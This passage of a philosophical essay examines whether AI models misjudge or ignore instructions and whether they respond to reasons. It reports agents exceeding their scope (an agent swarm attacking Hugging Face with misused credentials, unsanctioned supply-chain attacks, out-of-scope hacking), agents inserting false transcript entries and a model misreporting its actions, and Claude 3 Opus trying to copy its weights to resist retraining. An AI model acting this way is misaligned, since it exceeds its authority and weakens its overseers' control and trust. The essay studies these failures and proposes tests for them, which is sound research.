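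The third diagnosis does not seem to fit, even though many of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these programs. They could not have completed the exercise as instructed, but they could have kept to the restriction by stopping and reporting the problem.

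At least one agent refrained after concluding that the activity was malicious and that it should avoid it. Another kept using credentials it had no right to use, but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great. If these agents ran on the same weights as the others, those weights can produce restraint for a moral reason, which is roughly what weak reactivity requires. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack.

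The 90 per cent is not an estimate of how often an agent of this kind would exceed its scope, because the agents read one another's messages and so did not decide independently. METR also found most of its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, which leaves out those that never found it.

An evaluator could separate these influences by running single agents in a sealed copy of the environment. She would vary whether the exercise is solvable, whether messages from other agents are present, and whether those messages ask for help or assign work. If an agent exceeds its scope only when it receives assignments, it has probably misjudged who has authority. If it does so whenever the exercise is impossible, even without messages, it is probably giving the goal too much weight.

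She could also use Ward and colleagues' test and tell the agent that its exercise is broken and that it will receive full marks whatever it does. An agent that wanted only its own marks should then lose interest in Hugging Face. Other agents might stay interested, because METR found some that had risked failing their own exercises to get information for others. One agreed to end its run early, although it had a very large budget left, reasoning that the sacrifice was rational because its own chances might already be close to zero. The guarantee would have to cover the other agents' exercises too.

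### Exceeding authorisation in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used external tools when this could be unsafe.

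These reports, which draw on an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, do not include the instructions, the model's reasoning or the number of failures, so nobody can diagnose the failures from them. A model that goes ahead without asking has departed from an instruction only if the user required it to ask, or if the step went beyond what she had authorised. A model that reports its work inaccurately could be trying to conceal something, or it might have lost track of what it had done.

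GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task, and Jain told the newspaper that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. This suggests that the model may have recognised limits as well as its predecessor did but given more weight to finishing, like the agent that closed unread complaints to meet its Friday target. To test this, an evaluator could ask both models which steps in a task need permission, then compare how often each takes those steps without it.

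More is known about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated hacking scenarios with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued attacks even though its instructions explicitly put everything unlisted out of scope. It sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

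Such reasoning is hard to classify. If the instructions exclude everything unlisted, a model that thinks an unlisted action is allowed because nobody forbade it has misjudged. But a model that recognises the action as out of scope and then finds an exception is also failing to stick to its own judgement, which looks like a lapse of resolve. The claim that an attack was harmless may even have been true, if the model had realised that the targets were simulated. AISI accepts that this awareness could have influenced some of the behaviour, but still counts the attacks as failures to follow instructions. Rerunning the scenarios with a plain statement that the targets are simulated would help show how much the awareness mattered.

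OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the results of a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about 13 per 10,000). Which model stays within its scope better therefore depends on which situations the evaluator counts, much as Whittle's objection to Smith would lead us to expect.

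### What incidents add to experiments

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught the failures it saw when staff used its long-running model. Short tests are bound to miss some problems, such as a model losing track of a rule after several hours. Incidents also involve conflicts that nobody designed. The contest's instructions contradicted the Slack rule by accident, as instructions often do in ordinary work, so the model had less evidence that its obedience was being tested. The incident also had real consequences. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

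A single incident refutes the claim that a model always stays within its scope, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do in similar situations. Investigators often learn about an agent's failures but not how often it had the same opportunity to exceed its scope and didn't, and Smith's test depends on both.

After an incident in its own hacking tests, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and 1 of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). But these rates are for a single version of the instructions. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and that AISI considers this a possible cause. Without matching runs in which the instructions covered internet use, we cannot tell whether the agents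 misjudged an unclear boundary or ignored one they had understood.

Outside investigators also depend on the developer for their evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI made no other redactions important to its conclusions, except where the report notes them. The agents had also inserted false entries into about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the ones METR found were small tests.

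The agreed scope of the investigation excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful under different circumstances, and METR could not have tested this anyway. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. To recreate the conditions of the attack, however, OpenAI would have to switch off that model's safeguards against hacking, as it did for the original exercises.

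## Arguments over whether models respond to reasons at all

Asking whether an agent misjudged its instructions or ignored them assumes that the agent can respond to reasons. Some philosophers deny that AI models can, and better test results would not change their minds. Even if a model's output changed exactly when an instruction, a piece of evidence or a goal gave it reason to change, one could still ask whether the model was responding to reasons or only behaving as if it were.

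### The same role in a different material

Sekatskaya thinks that current reasoning models respond to reasons to some degree. She starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly a state that rain normally causes and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. A network state that played the same role would be the same belief. She leaves open whether models are conscious and does not claim that their minds are like ours overall.

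Functionalism alone does not show that any model has beliefs, since that depends on what goes on inside the network. She relies on interpretability research for evidence of this, including the J-space study, which supports a narrower conclusion than hers.

Sekatskaya then argues that responding to reasons does not require the ability to initiate action. Animals had to find food and escape predators long before any of them could think about reasons, so every animal that can reason can also act unprompted. A chatbot can analyse a problem in depth but does nothing until someone sends it a message. She concludes that the two abilities go together in animals only because of how animals evolved. If she is right, a model's passivity is no evidence that it cannot respond to reasons. This matters for instruction-following because a system that follows instructions is supposed to wait for them.

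Finally, she holds that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough, which a model has if it would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one other situation. She writes that current models "arguably" qualify because they have to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, and these aims often conflict. Her example is giving an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles how much of the truth to tell, so she argues that a model that handles this well must be tracking what people want. She then asks why a model that can respond to other people's reasons could not also respond to its own.

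Fischer and Ravizza rejected this standard as too weak. A model would meet it by taking account of one author's feelings on one occasion. Varying the details of the novel example would give better evidence. The friend might be about to send the book to publishers, might have written it only for his grandchildren, or might have changed only the font. A model that became franker in the first case and gentler in the second, but responded the same way in the third, would show the sort of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require.

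The word "recognise" is a bigger problem. Sekatskaya's critics think that language models no more recognise reasons than a thermostat does.

### Drawing a token and making a choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they write. He thinks responsibility requires the ability to undertake commitments, so an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them. It also requires what he calls intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts are about things for the agent itself. If someone thinks there is a dog in a yard, her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are instead like a thermometer's readings, which are about the temperature only because people interpret them that way. When a reading is wrong, the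 thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake.

The argument in Keshet's title concerns the random draw that picks each token. He argues that randomness does not make anyone the author of anything, even though different answers to the same prompt may look like choice.

This is true, but it does not show that models are unresponsive to reasons, because the network gives each possible token a probability before the draw. Suppose a model has just written its third sentence. If the user asked for three sentences, the network might give stopping a probability of 97 per cent, and if she asked for six, 2 per cent. The draw determines which answer she gets, but her request explains why stopping is likely in one case and unlikely in the other. The draw can also be turned off, which would remove the obstacle to choice if sampling were the only one. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*,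 tested models' moral judgements this way, so that the same prompt would always get the same answer.

Keshet also argues that models, including reasoning models, do not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they write. This argument would undermine competence as well as responsibility. A reasoning model may generate several solutions to a problem and keep the most common answer, but it then selects by frequency rather than by the strength of the reasons.

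In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because developers first train it to predict the next token. This leaves out the later training, which has other aims. It also confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but "leaving offspring" does not fully describe what people do. Keshet comes close to this fallacy when he concludes that models have no grasp of meaning from the fact that training captures regularities in language.

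Whether a model's answers depend on shallow associations is partly an empirical question. Millière and Buckner contrast the step from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat", which depends on those particular words, with a procedure that works regardless of content, such as a rule of logic. They describe an experiment in which a network learned to trace the values of variables through short programs. It first used shortcuts tied to particular content, but later learned a general procedure. The evidence on language models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. They seem to have a general procedure for syllogisms, but learned information about the world can override it. People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

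Keshet could accept all this and still insist that nothing in the network means anything to it. He replies to functionalists that producing the same outputs from the same inputs would not give a system's states any meaning for it. But Sekatskaya's functionalism concerns the causal roles of internal states, so two systems with the same outputs might have different beliefs.

Millière and Buckner report a more direct answer from Mollo and Millière, who argue that training on human preferences preserves internal states that contribute to accurate answers, and so gives those states the function of tracking the world. A state with that function can be wrong, and researchers can look for cases where it is. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If its activations encode the subject as plural, and correcting them also corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the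 subject. This conclusion still depends on a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, and Keshet could reply that the error means nothing to the model.

I don't think this last disagreement affects competence. A model follows an instruction only if its output depends on what the instruction says, and not merely on the surface form of the words. Experiments can test this whether or not the instruction has meaning for the model in Keshet's sense.

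### Commitments that bind

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad doubts that people should treat a model's explanation of an answer as its reasons, as they often do. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares making a claim to making a move in a game where other people keep score. The speaker commits herself to the claim and to whatever follows from it, given what else she accepts. Calling a raspberry red normally commits her to its being ripe, while calling a blackberry red commits her to its being unripe. If new evidence conflicts with a claim, she may lose her entitlement to it and have to withdraw or repair it.

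In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation instead, partly because such companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider in more critical terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It called the concerns serious but kept its conclusion. Finally, he told it to suppose long-term studies had found that companions worsen mental health. Claude answered that this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban more defensible, but it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational agent would revise a view without clearly revising its own.

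Muhammad accepts that a single conversation is a narrow test. The model may also have been right to hedge, since he had only stipulated the studies, and "if that is so" is a sensible reply to evidence that one cannot check. Muhammad answers that he objects to the model using caution to avoid taking a position, not to the caution itself. An evaluator could test whether the model had revised its claim by supplying detailed reports of real studies and later asking for something that depends on the old claim, such as a leaflet for people thinking of trying a companion. If the leaflet still promised comfort without qualification, the model would not have withdrawn the claim, however well it had discussed the conflict. If the leaflet left the promise out, the revision would have had an effect even if the model never admitted an error.

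Muhammad acknowledges that people hedge in much the same way. But he replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can remind her of what she said and hold her to it, whereas the reader supplies most of the continuity in Claude's answers. This is a good point about separate conversations, since each one starts without any record of the last unless the software stores notes. Within one conversation, however, the earlier messages remain in the input and can constrain what the model writes next.

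Muhammad's objection therefore applies only partly to competence. A model that nobody can hold next week to what it says today is a poor candidate for responsibility, and he advises institutions not to accept its explanations in place of justifications from accountable people. Such a model may still follow today's instructions well. But a model that agrees in its second message not to mention prices and then lists them in its ninth has failed to follow an instruction.

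Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to make commitment experimentally testable. He distinguishes it from conformity, since someone can be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that she does too little about it, and a system can conform to a rule without being committed to it. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from a network, and he thinks it is unclear what sensitivity to reasons would amount to in causal terms.

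Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural condition. A system is committed to an aim if and only if, when its internal limits change, it can change its strategy to keep performing as well as its resources allow. For example, an evaluator could sharply reduce how much reasoning an agent may write before it answers. An agent committed to a length limit might stop planning its style and spend its remaining tokens counting sentences, while one that merely conformed might keep its old routine and run out of tokens. The result would be evidence about the agent's competence even if Fleig-Goldstein is wrong that this capacity is enough for responsibility. But if developers had prepared a separate fallback for each shortage, the agent would resemble Smith's man with a separate part of his brain for each question.

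### Responding to something as a reason

Smoke is a reason to leave a building. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but not as a reason, and it makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a fire. A person who would leave because smoke suggests a fire will stay if she sees that the smoke is coming from burnt toast.

A reason can even cause the action it supports without the person acting for that reason. In an example from Heering, Miriam realises that her climbing partner is plotting to drop her into a crevasse, and that this is her last chance to prevent it. The realisation makes her so nervous that she drops her partner. She had a reason to drop her partner, and becoming aware of that reason caused her to do so, but only by making her nervous.

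Suppose a user explains to a model at great length why he needs a short answer. His explanation fills nearly all the space available for the conversation, so the software cuts the answer off after three sentences. The explanation gave a reason for brevity and also caused it, but the model did not respond to it as a reason. An evaluator could show this by replacing the explanation with an equally long recipe, which would also cut the answer short.

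Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Millière and Buckner discuss Paul Boghossian's "taking condition", on which someone draws an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Keshet similarly requires that a model recognise reasons as reasons. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think such conditions make reasoning too intellectual, because they exclude animals and much of what people do unconsciously. For example, a driver who brakes for a child does not usually pause to judge that the child's presence supports braking.

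On a less demanding account, whether a system responds to a reason depends on how it uses the consideration. Other facts can cancel or outweigh a reason, and the same reason can support different actions in different circumstances. The table shows two hypothetical models that write five sentences by default. Model F has learned to associate the phrase "my screen" with short answers, while Model G uses information about what the user can see.

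| What the user writes | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| My screen only fits three sentences | 3 sentences | 3 sentences |
| My screen only fits three sentences, but I'll print this | 3 sentences | 5 sentences |
| Anything after the third sentence gets cut off | 5 sentences | 3 sentences |
| My screen only fits three sentences. Can I take these two medicines together? (The combination is dangerous) | 3 sentences, no warning | 3 sentences, warning first |

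In the first row, both models respond to a consideration that is a reason, but only G treats it as a reason across the other rows. Keshet could still deny that G takes anything to be a reason. That would not count against G's competence, because G does what a user hopes for when she explains her situation instead of giving an order.

Porter's definition of reason-responsiveness is too loose to separate the two models. It counts an AI system as responsive if the system adjusts its moral judgements in response to new factors, including personal relationships and social pressure. Porter's hypothesis would have failed if the judgements had never changed. But pressure from other people is often no reason to change a moral judgement. By this standard, a system would show responsiveness by giving in to a bullying user but not by holding firm.

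### Possibilities or explanations

An action that responds to a reason does not match that reason by accident. Heering distinguishes two accounts of what makes the match non-accidental. The modal account requires the action and the reason to go together in enough of the relevant possible situations. Smith's account and Fischer and Ravizza's are both modal. The explanatory account, which Heering defends, requires the reason to explain the action in the right way, whatever would have happened in other situations.

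He adds that the explanation must be unified, meaning that it does not split into independent explanations. Suppose a user asks for three sentences and gets three. If she asked because her screen is small, and the model wrote three because it always does, the match is a coincidence with two unrelated explanations. If the model wrote three because she asked for three, the match has a single explanation.

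Heering uses an example from Duncan Pritchard to show how the accounts differ. Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, yet he does not know the temperature. A similar case would be a model that writes three sentences whatever the user asks for, and a program that sends it only requests for three sentences. In every similar situation in which this model writes three sentences, the user has asked for three. A simple modal test would count its answers as responses to the requested length, although the requested length plays no part in producing them.

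The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. In an example Heering takes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, a chess player finds the move that saves her queen. She deserves credit for finding it, even though she could easily have slept badly and missed it. Likewise, a model may keep to a limit in a short conversation, even though the conversation could easily have included two hundred pages of documents that would have made it fail. Its answer can still be a response to the limit.

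A defender of the modal account can change which situations count. She can bypass the program that selects the requests and leave out the documents. Heering replies that blind spots like Milena's with David can be too narrow for any such adjustment.

The choice between the modal and explanatory accounts affects what an evaluator can learn from varied prompts. If the modal account is right, the pass rate measures responsiveness to reasons itself, and the main difficulty is choosing the prompts. If the explanatory account is right, the pass rate is only evidence about what explained a particular answer. It can mislead because a model may use the limit to pass the other prompts but reach this answer from memory.

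Interventions inside the network give more direct evidence about a particular answer, but they can also mislead. Suppose researchers disable the part of a network that they think applied a three-sentence limit, and the model still writes three sentences. That part may have done nothing, or it may have produced the original answer and another part took over once it was disabled, as Black would have done if Jones had wavered. To find out, the researchers would have to disable the possible backup too.

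Evaluators still need varied prompts on Heering's account. He holds that to respond to a reason is to exercise a capacity to respond to reasons, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a model has a capacity without looking at what it does in other situations. To assess instruction-following competence, an evaluator needs evidence of both how widely the ability extends and what explains the successes.

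### Whose reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account to the question of how people can remain in control of machines such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Because those reasons belong to people, the system needs none of its own. Keshet could accept this, since he thinks responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

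An agent can obey someone's words without tracking her reasons. Suppose an owner tells an agent to post its results only to Slack because she wants to keep them inside the company. If the agent posted them to a Slack channel shared with outsiders, it would obey the instruction but fail to track her reason for it. The people in charge may also have conflicting reasons, as when an operator wants short answers to save money and a user wants long ones. The tracking condition then needs a ranking of whose reasons prevail.

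Sekatskaya asks whether a model can respond to reasons of its own. She describes an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus had information about new training that conflicted with its existing values. In one setting, when given the opportunity, it tried to copy its weights out of Anthropic's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time. Without information about the new training, it did so only 0.5 per cent of the time. Sekatskaya regards such behaviour as rational and responsive to reasons from the model's own perspective.

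The gap between these rates is good evidence that the information influenced the model. It does not show that the model was protecting its values, because stories about machines that resist their makers might have taught it to associate retraining with escape. Experimenters could test this by telling the model about new training that would leave its values unchanged. If the escape attempts then stopped, Sekatskaya's reading would be more plausible. By the tracking condition, though, the model would be responding skilfully to the wrong reasons, and its skill would make the loss of control worse.

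Haas and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators test models for moral competence as well as moral performance. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. This distinction is close to the one between succeeding at an instruction once and being able to follow it. Moral competence requires more than Porter's definition, which any adjustment to new factors satisfies, and less than Keshet's conditions, since a model could be competent without being open to blame.

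An evaluator can use the question about the two medicines as a test. The warning should disappear if she replaces one medicine with a harmless one, but stay if she changes only the user's name. Many moral questions are harder to use because people disagree about the right answer, and Sekatskaya points out that even experts in ethics have no agreed list of values. An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by testing what influences the answer instead of whether it is right. People who disagree about whether to lie about a friend's novel can still agree that his feelings and his plans for the book matter and that the font does not.
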